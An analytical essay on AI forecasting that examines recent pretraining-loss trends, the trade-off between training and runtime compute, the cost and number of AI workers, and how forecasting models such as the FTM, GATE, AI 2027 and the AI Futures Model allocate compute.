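Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Ajeya Cotra also wrote the 2020 report that Davidson built on. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. On these trend lines, loss fell further in the nine months after February 2026 than in the four years before. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

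The reports of a stall were fairly accurate for OpenAI at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had little better perplexity than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models must have come from reinforcement learning, longer thinking and other work after pretraining. Perplexity began falling again with GPT-5.3.

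It is less clear how long the fast decline will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, using compute it already had. In that case the decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR now puts OpenAI's speed-up at four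 to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

There are also some doubts about the measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Newer models train on more code, which could inflate their scores on a test made of code. The data also don't include training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms and data. This gap matters less for a model like Davidson's, because effective compute combines the two.

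### What loss leaves out

Scores on other tests did not follow the loss curve, though they should have if pretraining determined ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of ordinary models. This began in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR saw no matching break in the trends of two broad measures of ability, its own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

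The difference in timing between companies points to reinforcement learning. In a November 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Techkoll relates a similar report from Kaplan at Anthropic that large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI scores of the company's models a lot but barely changed their loss.

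Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the best public models' overall improvement of 13.3 points a year (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

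These comparisons show that *pretraining* compute isn't enough to predict ability, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning, which also uses training compute, from that of longer thinking, which uses runtime compute. METR researchers proposed a way to connect the two in a research note of December 5, 2026. Techkoll describes the note as a hypothesis that received less review than METR's usual reports. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. On the curve, better pretraining moves a model to the right, while reinforcement learning lets it climb higher before extra thinking stops helping.

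### Can a forecast keep two kinds of compute?

Forecasters have a good case for keeping Davidson's split. A developer still pays for training once and for runtime compute on every job, even with reasoning models. Every point on the trade-off curve is still a pair of numbers, one for each kind of compute. The FTM can already represent most of that curve, because its option for replacing training with runtime compute includes an exchange rate, which sets the slope, and a cap, which sets where the trade-off ends.

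Training compute also still matters a lot in the data on reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more of it scored higher at every token budget, and that returns to longer thinking diminished in every period since 2024. Thinking longer does not let a model do a task far beyond its training. Reinforcement learning can also fit into the scheme as an algorithmic improvement that raises effective training compute, which is roughly how Epoch AI treated the early reasoning models. But algorithmic progress in the FTM also increases the number of AIs that the chips can run, while longer thinking reduces it.

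One argument for replacing the split is that training compute is no longer uniform. A FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model in different ways than a FLOP of pretraining, so two models with the same total can have different curves. By a simple count, Grok 4's reinforcement learning only doubled its training compute, an increase of 0.3 OOMs, but a forecaster can't tell from that number how much better the model became at using a long time to think. The same problem arises in regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a limit of 1e24 FLOP for training runs and a separate limit of 1e23 FLOP for training after pretraining.

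Reusing reasoning traces is a more serious difficulty because it makes the curve depend on what developers did earlier. In the FTM, AIs improve the next training run by doing research, but their work in other jobs does not contribute. If developers train on that work, running today's models for a year reduces how much thinking next year's models need, and may also raise the level they can reach. The effect would be strongest in programming and maths, which are also the skills that AI research uses most. Each round of reuse could take much less time than a new pretraining run.

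A two-dimensional threshold is probably enough for a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude and several decades, because an error of half an order of magnitude in the exchange rate between training and runtime compute matters little at that scale. A forecast of the next few years needs to include at least one more connection, the effect of runtime compute on later training, though it could still count the two separately. Estimating that effect requires knowing how much one FLOP spent on writing good reasoning traces reduces the compute that later models need, which developers haven't published.

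## Does costlier thinking mean fewer AI workers and slower automation?

A developer can reach a new ability sooner by having a model think for longer instead of training a larger one, but it can then run fewer copies at first. With Davidson's best-guess numbers, there could still be about a billion AI workers. If AGI is much easier to train than he thought, there might be only a hundred. How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly the compute needed for thinking falls and how quickly companies add chips. At recent rates, making up for a tenfold increase in thinking takes about a year.

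### How many workers the training chips can run

When a training run ends, the number of workers its chips can run is:

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × runtime requirement)

Suppose longer thinking makes the training run x OOMs smaller but raises the runtime requirement by y OOMs, an exchange rate of y/x. The number of copies then falls by x + y OOMs, because the training run uses fewer chips and each worker needs more of them.

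The table applies this to two training requirements, with 1e7 seconds of training throughout.

| | Training run (2020-FLOP) | Runtime requirement (2020-FLOP/s) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is hard to train | 1e36 | 1e16 | 10 trillion |
| The same, with x = 2 and y = 2 | 1e34 | 1e18 | 1 billion |
| AGI is easy to train | 1e28 | 1e16 | 100,000 |
| The same, with x = 1 and y = 2 | 1e27 | 1e18 | 100 |

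If AGI is hard to train, the extra thinking cuts the number of AI workers the developer could run by 99.99%, which still leaves enough for about a third of the world's jobs. The cut is 99.9% if AGI is easy to train, but the developer is then left with too few workers to staff one large office. The FTM's surplus of runtime compute can therefore disappear. AI able to do every job would arrive earlier than without the extra thinking, but a shortage of chips would then slow its spread.

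The runtime requirement is measured in FLOP, not tokens. If the 1e34 run produced a model a tenth of the size, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, using a hundred times as many tokens would make y only 1, and the chips could run 10 billion workers.

If an AGI that is easy to train needed only 1e13 FLOP/s before any extra thinking, the last row would show 100,000 workers instead of 100. Chips from outside the training run would raise all the counts further.

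### The argument for a slower takeoff

Forecasters used to expect the first human-level AI to cost much less than human labour. Companies could then deploy it immediately at a large profit, which they could spend on chips to run more of it. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that long thinking weakens this loop, because each tenfold increase in thinking can make the AI up to ten times as expensive to use. For a while, human-level AI might even cost more than the people it could replace. That would give safety researchers time to study it, and governments time to see what it does, before it transforms the economy.

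Ord also expects fewer copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If the model needs a hundred times as much thinking, the same chips can do only 1% as much work. The developer could run 1% as many copies at the same speed, or run as many as before and let each take a hundred times as long. Amodei estimated that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

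The cost of running the best models has been rising. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of running three benchmarks on the highest-scoring model at the time grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Each token generally got cheaper, but the record-setting models were larger and used more tokens.

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact on the world, and notes that regulation and other obstacles could separate the two. Thinking that uses a lot of runtime compute is another such obstacle. It can make AI able to do a job sooner without making AI do most of that work any sooner.

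Long thinking delays AI's impact only if training stops improving. If training keeps improving, a developer can run a few expensive copies early and switch to a better-trained model once it has one. Takeoff then lasts longer, but only because it starts earlier. If training stalls, there is no better-trained model to switch to, and automation of the whole economy is delayed. Ord was writing when a stall looked plausible, but OpenAI's pretraining results from 2026 make it look less likely.

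### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI replied to Ord that falling prices may soon make up for the extra cost of long thinking. Estimates of how quickly prices fall vary a lot.

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 how fast the price per token fell for models that could match a given benchmark score. For models that matched GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year, and declines for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were all recent, so they may not continue.

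Price per token can be misleading, because a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates that costs fall 73-fold or 27-fold a year avoid this problem by counting all the tokens needed to run the benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The 27-fold figure leaves out a score level whose trend began with the very expensive o1. Including that level would raise the figure to an absurd 32,000-fold.

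Gundlach and colleagues also counted the tokens used, but found a decline of only 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of this came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms after looking at open-weight models, which any company can host, and removing the effect of hardware improvements.

The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to cancel out a hundredfold increase in the cost of thinking.

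| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time to cancel a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | 9 to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Ruiloba Portilla, cost of running the index | 27 to 73-fold | 13 to 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running a benchmark | 5 to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | About 3-fold | 4.2 years |

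The bottom row matters most for the number of workers. If chips get cheaper or AI companies accept smaller profits, customers can afford more AI, but a given set of chips can run more copies only if the work takes less computation.

Prices seem to fall fastest for new abilities. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. If AGI followed this pattern, any initial period of high costs would be fairly short. But the evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems and is the benchmark that most resembles a job. The central estimate there was a 4.7-fold yearly fall, but the data were also consistent with no fall.

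People who always want the best model may not notice much of this decline. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices per token halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest of three tiers of models and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while the flagship tier showed almost no trend. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The price cuts of summer 2026 were similarly uneven. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut prices by 80% for its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 20% for the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra.

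Distilling long reasoning into shorter reasoning is one likely cause of the falling prices. These estimates already include its effect, so a forecaster who adds a separate discount for it would count it twice.

### What an agent costs next to a person

Falling prices matter less if AI is already much cheaper than people at the same task. In most comparisons it is, although AI gets more expensive near the limit of what it can do.

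In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially*, Ord used a METR chart that plots models' time horizons against spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

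At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). The cost rose steeply for longer tasks. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour near its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed. Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, so Ord concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But he warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of the older, more expensive o1.

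A more serious problem with the method is that METR's chart shows the most a model may spend on any one task. To reach a two-hour time horizon, a model has to succeed at some tasks much longer than two hours, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Dividing that limit by two hours therefore overstates the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task.

Costs are much lower in METR's records of individual runs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Recent leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks near their time horizon, and this share didn't rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons. These figures may be too favourable, because models probably succeed most often on the tasks that need the least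 work.

Other comparisons give similar results. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. PPC Land's *AI agents complete human work 88% faster but with significant quality gaps* gives average costs of $24.79 per task for human workers, $2.39 for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 for one using GPT-4o. The agents' work was often worse than the humans'.

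If an AI costs 3% of a person's pay, it can use about 30 times as much thinking (1.5 orders of magnitude) before it costs as much as the person. If extra thinking raised its cost a hundredfold, it would cost three times as much as the person until prices fell.

Some employers already spend more on AI than on staff. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Uber's engineers reportedly used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. These totals don't show that AI is more expensive for the same work. An engineer who uses many agents at once can run up a large bill even if each job is cheap, and Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its compute costs may include experiments.

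More expensive AI can also be better value. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026) simulated software teams that combine people with AI agents. Teams with medium or highly capable agents cost less than all-human teams in almost every scenario, while weak agents gave no consistent advantage. Better agents cost more per token, but they introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision, and the resulting savings outweighed the higher price. A company might therefore prefer a few copies that think for a long time to many that answer quickly and make mistakes.

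### How many workers today's chips could run

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI assumed that the company had chips equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, 44% of which ran models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total at 1.7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. With the same share running models for users and the same assumptions about GPT-5, that many chips would support about 11 million workers.

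A cruder method gives a similar number. The newsletter post *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models can already do, half an hour on one H100 equals an hour of expert work. A chip running all day would then do the work of six people working eight hours each, and 44% of OpenAI's chips would do the work of about 4.5 million people.

The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power can support 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that each one produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or nearly 3 million per working day. This is within the range that Epoch AI derived from software tasks, so the two estimates differ mainly on how many tokens the world's chips produce. One of the post's three methods starts from about $90 billion a year in revenue. Revenue reflects how much AI work customers buy, which could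 be much less than the chips could do.

All these counts are for tasks that AI can already do, with the amount of thinking that models use now.

More thinking per job would delay automation of the whole economy. The world has about 3 billion workers, so 11 million AI workers is 2.4 OOMs short. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If that continued, and better algorithms kept cutting the computation per task threefold a year, the number of AI workers would grow twelvefold a year and reach 3 billion in a little over two years. Ten times as much thinking per job would add eleven months, and a hundred times as much would add nearly two years. The delays could be longer, because one company can't keep quadrupling its chips every year for long before chip production limits it.

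The same growth rate gives a rough idea of what happens when AGI is easy to train. Suppose a developer has finished a training run of 1e27 2020-FLOP, and can run 100 copies of the model with the long thinking it needs to perform as AGI. If training runs also grow twelvefold a year, the developer finishes a 1e28 run about eleven months later, and can then run 100,000 AGIs that don't need the extra thinking. It can run 10 billion about five and a half years after the first AGI. Davidson uses that number to mark the point where AIs clearly surpass humanity's collective abilities. If training instead stays at 1e27, reaching 10 billion takes almost seven and a half years. Either period would be shorter if the AGIs sped up research, but 100 of them wouldn't speed it up much.

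### AI research needs fewer workers

Matching the number of employees at the leading AI companies, roughly 10,000, would be much easier. If every job took a hundred times as much thinking as it does now, OpenAI's chips could still run about 110,000 digital workers. A discovery also has to be made only once. If an AI spends $10,000 on compute to find a better training method, every later model can use it, but an AI that needs $10,000 of compute to prepare a tax return needs it again for the next customer.

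But more copies can be valuable in research, especially once AI can do most of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of runtime compute produces on those tasks. Standard growth models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

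In Tadepalli's model, L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. As long as α is below X/(L + X), research output is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which means extra work doesn't make up for it very well. When α is above X/(L + X), output is L + X, because there isn't enough AI labour for all the tasks AI can do, so people have to help with them.

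The table shows the results, with 1 as the output of the human researchers alone.

| AI labour compared with human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as much | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| The same amount | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |

If 100 AGIs joined 10,000 human researchers, output would rise by 1%, however many tasks the AGIs could do. This limits the argument that a few very capable copies can replace many. The few copies would have to be far more productive than people, or do things that no person can do, which the model doesn't include.

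Thinking that uses more compute also reduces research output more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose it cuts AI labour from 100 times the human amount to 10 times. Output falls by about a fifth if AI can do half the tasks, and by more than four fifths if it can do 90%.

Tadepalli then estimates whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each doubling of cumulative research would have to more than double both efficiency and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on output. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the limit. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. This is a problem for a developer that relies on ever longer thinking, because it gives up efficiency to gain capability.

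The efficiency estimate may also be too high. It is based mostly on how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, and the model assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do. If tasks that AI has just learned take much more thinking than older ones, average efficiency grows more slowly than estimated.

On at least one real research problem, something other than money limited what AI could do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to speed up training by 1%. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, although the same money would have paid people for a speedup of about 4%.

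## How do later automation models divide compute?

Since 2023, forecasters have updated Davidson's model and built several new ones. The later models still treat training and running a model as separate uses of chips. They differ in whether experiments get their own share, whether longer thinking lets a model do harder tasks, and who decides how to divide the chips. Epoch AI's GATE model includes thinking time per task. The forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, mostly leave out thinking time and give experiments a large and growing share of the chips.

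### The Crunch Time update of the FTM

An update of the FTM in early 2025 changed two of the model's inputs but kept its structure. The update used the term "crunch time" for the years between "wake up" and full automation.

The update raised the estimated growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times to about 12 times a year. Epoch AI's data showed that each year, training runs used four to five times as many physical FLOP and algorithms became about three times as efficient. The update also cut the training requirement for AGI from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms.

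The update gets its lower requirement by assuming that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had about 1e27 FLOP of effective training compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's spacing puts about 6 OOMs between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so these systems were a little over 5 OOMs short of doing all of them. The 2.5% figure is hard to check, and the update treats anything from 1% to 10% as plausible.

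| Change to the FTM's inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower AGI requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from the online version of the FTM and is a few years earlier than the dates in Davidson's 2023 report. The update set growth rates by hand for its final forecast and slowed them over time, partly because training runs would otherwise need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars soon after 2030. This gave dates of 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and 2035 in the conservative one, with an average of 2030. In the aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which was clearly too early.

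Part of the faster growth comes from a change in how the FTM divides chips. The update kept the growth of the world's spending on chips the same but made the share used for AI training grow faster. The FTM caps that share at 10%, so this source of growth runs out sooner.

The lower training requirement leaves far fewer chips for running AGIs when the first one arrives. If the runtime requirement stays at 1e16 FLOP/s, the chips used for a four-month training run could run 2 billion AGIs, compared with 10 trillion at the old training requirement. That is still 100,000 times the 20,000 good software researchers in Davidson's estimate, but fewer than the world's 3 billion workers.

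Developers can also replace less training with longer thinking. At an exchange rate of 1, a developer using only its training chips could previously have skipped 4.3 OOMs of training and still automated AI software research. Under the new requirement, it can skip 2.5 OOMs. To automate the whole economy, it could previously have skipped 1.8 OOMs and now can't skip any, although using the world's other chips would help. If the training run uses at most a tenth of the world's chips, the world's chips together could run at least 20 billion AGIs.

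The shortage may again disappear if an AGI that is easier to train is also smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, the runtime requirement would fall by about 1.85 orders of magnitude, and the training chips could run about 140 billion AGIs.

The update doesn't examine longer thinking in depth. It suggests that the methods behind o1 might speed up algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x or more per year, which would make events look more like the aggressive scenario. But counting longer thinking as a better algorithm would overstate how many copies the chips can run.

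### GATE: a planner divides the chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, as the FTM does, but an imaginary planner allocates the economy's resources. The planner tries to maximize people's consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate each task. At every moment, it divides effective compute between training AIs and running them on the tasks they can do.

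GATE has no separate share of compute for experiments. Its planner pays for research on chips and algorithms in dollars, and the model doesn't split that money between researchers and computing. GATE also adds all training compute to a single run that keeps growing, rather than modeling separate runs. This simplification makes little difference when training budgets grow exponentially, because the latest additions make up most of the total.

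GATE's rule for longer thinking has the same form as Ord's. If the largest training run is T and the AI uses M times the minimum runtime compute on a task, it can do anything that would normally need a training run of:

T × M^(1/c)

GATE sets the exchange rate, c, at 2 and caps M at 100,000. At that rate, the maximum M makes up for a training run about 316 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) too small.

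One of the 5 OOMs in M comes from using models without the extra-long training that developers use to reduce runtime compute. The other 4 come from techniques such as longer thinking, and they replace 2 OOMs of training. That trade is at the upper end of what the measurements support for most tasks. Users of the online version can set c anywhere from 1 to 4 and the cap on M from 1,000 to 10 million. At the most generous settings, runtime compute could replace 7 OOMs of training, although the paper says such trades rarely span more than a few OOMs.

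Under GATE's default settings, runtime compute has a large effect on which tasks AI can do. GATE assumes that AI can already automate 10% of tasks. This share starts to rise after a training run of about 4e30 FLOP and reaches 100% at about 3e36 FLOP. After a run of 1e33 FLOP, AI can do 47% of tasks with the minimum runtime compute and 85% with the maximum.

However, doing the extra tasks raises the runtime compute for each digital worker by the same factor as in the earlier FTM example, (R/T)^c, where R is the training run the task would normally need. The hardest tasks take at least 1e24 FLOP a year per worker, or about 3e16 FLOP/s. This is close to Davidson's figures, though GATE counts FLOP relative to 2025 algorithms.

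The table shows what this means for the hardest tasks, assuming the planner uses as much compute running AIs on them in a year as the training run used.

| Largest training run | Runtime compute per worker | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3e36 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP a year | 3 trillion |
| 3e35 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP a year | 3 billion |
| 1e34 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP a year | 100,000 |

In GATE, AI can do every task after a training run of 1e34, but it can't replace many people at the hardest tasks until the run is perhaps ten times larger. In the meantime, both people and digital workers do those tasks.

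This gives the planner a reason to keep training. A run ten times larger cuts the runtime compute for tasks beyond the old run's reach by a factor of up to 100. It doesn't reduce the compute for easier tasks, which already take the minimum. Once the run passes 3e36, further training has no value in GATE, and the planner should use every chip to run AIs. Real developers would probably keep training, because a better model can do work that no person does now. GATE's fixed task list leaves out such work.

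Unlike GATE's planner, real companies compete with one another and can't see the future. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model may therefore give the wrong pace of progress, and that it can't represent a company delaying or rushing the release of a new system. The planner's split of compute also differs from the cheapest split for a single developer, because the planner weighs today's output against the benefit of a better AI model for years to come.

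It is unclear how much the trade between runtime and training compute affects GATE's dates. The GATE paper suggests trying different gaps between early and full automation, different returns to research, limits on chip production and legal caps on training runs, but not different exchange rates. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the Crunch Time update, the default settings let AI do every task roughly 2.3 years earlier than it could without extra runtime compute. The gain would be about 1.2 years with an exchange rate of 4 and 4.6 years with a rate of 1. Actual automation would move by less, because the first digital workers on the hardest tasks need so much compute.

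### AI 2027: experiments take over

The AI 2027 scenario has a more detailed compute budget. Its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how the leading AI company would divide its chips each year until the end of 2027. The estimates for 2024 are based on OpenAI.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
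| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The company's total compute grows sixtyfold over this period, from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 15 million. Training therefore gets more compute in late 2027 than in 2026, even though its share halves. Nearly all of that training is reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, because the company did its last big pretraining run in 2026.

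The share of compute for running AI researchers stays at 6% even after they can do most of the research. Dean's reason is that the company already has plenty of AI labour by then, and running more would take chips away from experiments.

In early 2027, that 6% runs 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed, which equals the thinking of 6 million people. If each job took ten times as much thinking, the company would still have the equivalent of 600,000 people. By the end of the year, it has 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens per second, up from 230.

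The number of copies depends heavily on how fast they run. Dean calculated that 1,000 specialised chips, each about as powerful as 100 H100s, could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The fast copies would produce only about 7% as many tokens in total, because chips work much less efficiently on small batches. A company that wants long chains of thought finished quickly therefore needs more compute both to generate the extra tokens and to generate them faster.

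The forecast assigns a level of ability to each quarter, from superhuman programmers in early 2027 to superintelligence at the end of the year, and doesn't make ability depend on how much the AIs think per task. Over the same period, the scenario's multiplier for AI research progress rises from 4 to 2,000. Since the number of copies doubles and their speed nearly doubles, nearly all of that increase has to come from the AIs getting better at research.

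The budget does include long thinking as a way to make training data. Dean guessed that OpenAI used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for this throughout 2024. In one example, GPT-4o generates 500 trillion tokens, and a program searches and grades them to leave about 30 trillion good ones. AI 2027 thus gives a fifth or more of all compute to the kind of reuse that the FTM leaves out. The forecast doesn't include an estimate of how much less thinking the next model needs as a result.

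Dean calls the division of compute "a best guess not an informed forecast", and Dean's figures for 2024 only partly match later estimates. Epoch AI estimated that serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending that year, close to Dean's estimate of a third. But Epoch AI also estimated that most of the research and development compute went to research and experiments, while Dean gave experiments 4% of the total and training runs 40%. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement, because Epoch AI counts unreleased models as research.

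In the scenario, compute for experiments grows about 500-fold between 2024 and late 2027. More chips account for a sixtyfold increase, and giving experiments a larger share multiplies that by almost nine. If experiments already took half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, a 35% share in 2027 would be a decrease, and compute for experiments would grow only about 40-fold. Dean gives a single set of shares for each period, so the forecast doesn't show how much slower research would be in that case.

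So far, AI progress has been slower than in the scenario. Its authors calculated in 2026 that actual progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast.

### The AI Futures Model

The group behind AI 2027 replaced its forecasting models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new one, which follows AI research through three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model calls an AI that can do this an Automated Coder.
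2. AI develops the "research taste" of the best human researchers, meaning that it's as good as they are at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows down.

The model divides compute among training, experiments and running AIs. Having more AIs write code speeds up experiments at first, but this helps less and less as the company runs short of chips for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. In these takeoffs, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips.

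Research taste affects the results a lot. With one author's settings, there is a 26% chance that AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. The author raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model leaves out, such as AI improving chip design and production.

In the AI Futures Model, ability depends on effective training compute. To estimate how much an Automated Coder needs, the December version extends the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR's tests included reasoning models, so the trend includes whatever they gained from longer thinking, and those gains are counted in the forecast as coming from training and algorithms. This may have little effect on the predicted arrival date of the Automated Coder, as long as the amount of thinking keeps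 growing at the same pace. It is a bigger problem for estimating how many copies a company can run on that date, because a time horizon doesn't show how much runtime compute the model used to reach it.

In 2026, the developers themselves wrote that it seems increasingly questionable to treat training compute as a single number that determines ability.

As in AI 2027, the model divides compute according to assumptions about how companies will behave. When a reader asked why it doesn't use the best division instead, one of the developers replied that they had expected this to affect the results less than other improvements, and that "best" was hard to define. For example, a company that wants the most capable model possible by the end of the year should spend all its compute on experiments until a particular day, then switch all of it to training, which no real company does.

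The developer suggested testing whether a division is efficient by taking one chip away from running AIs and working out how many chips experiments would need to gain to keep research at the same speed. If the answer isn't exactly one, the company could speed up research by moving chips between the two uses. The developer expected the model to fail this test. GATE's planner passes the equivalent test for training and running by design, because it keeps moving compute until no further change helps.

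The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and another's moved by a similar amount, mainly because the two authors now thought METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

A later revision also estimated the requirement for an Automated Coder from how much AI already speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. In the revision, the company has to train a new model with the algorithm first, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The FTM also lets better algorithms improve AI immediately, and the Crunch Time update lists this as a likely reason that the FTM's takeoff is too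 fast. Simulating the training run also lets the group estimate what would happen if governments limited the compute available for AI development.

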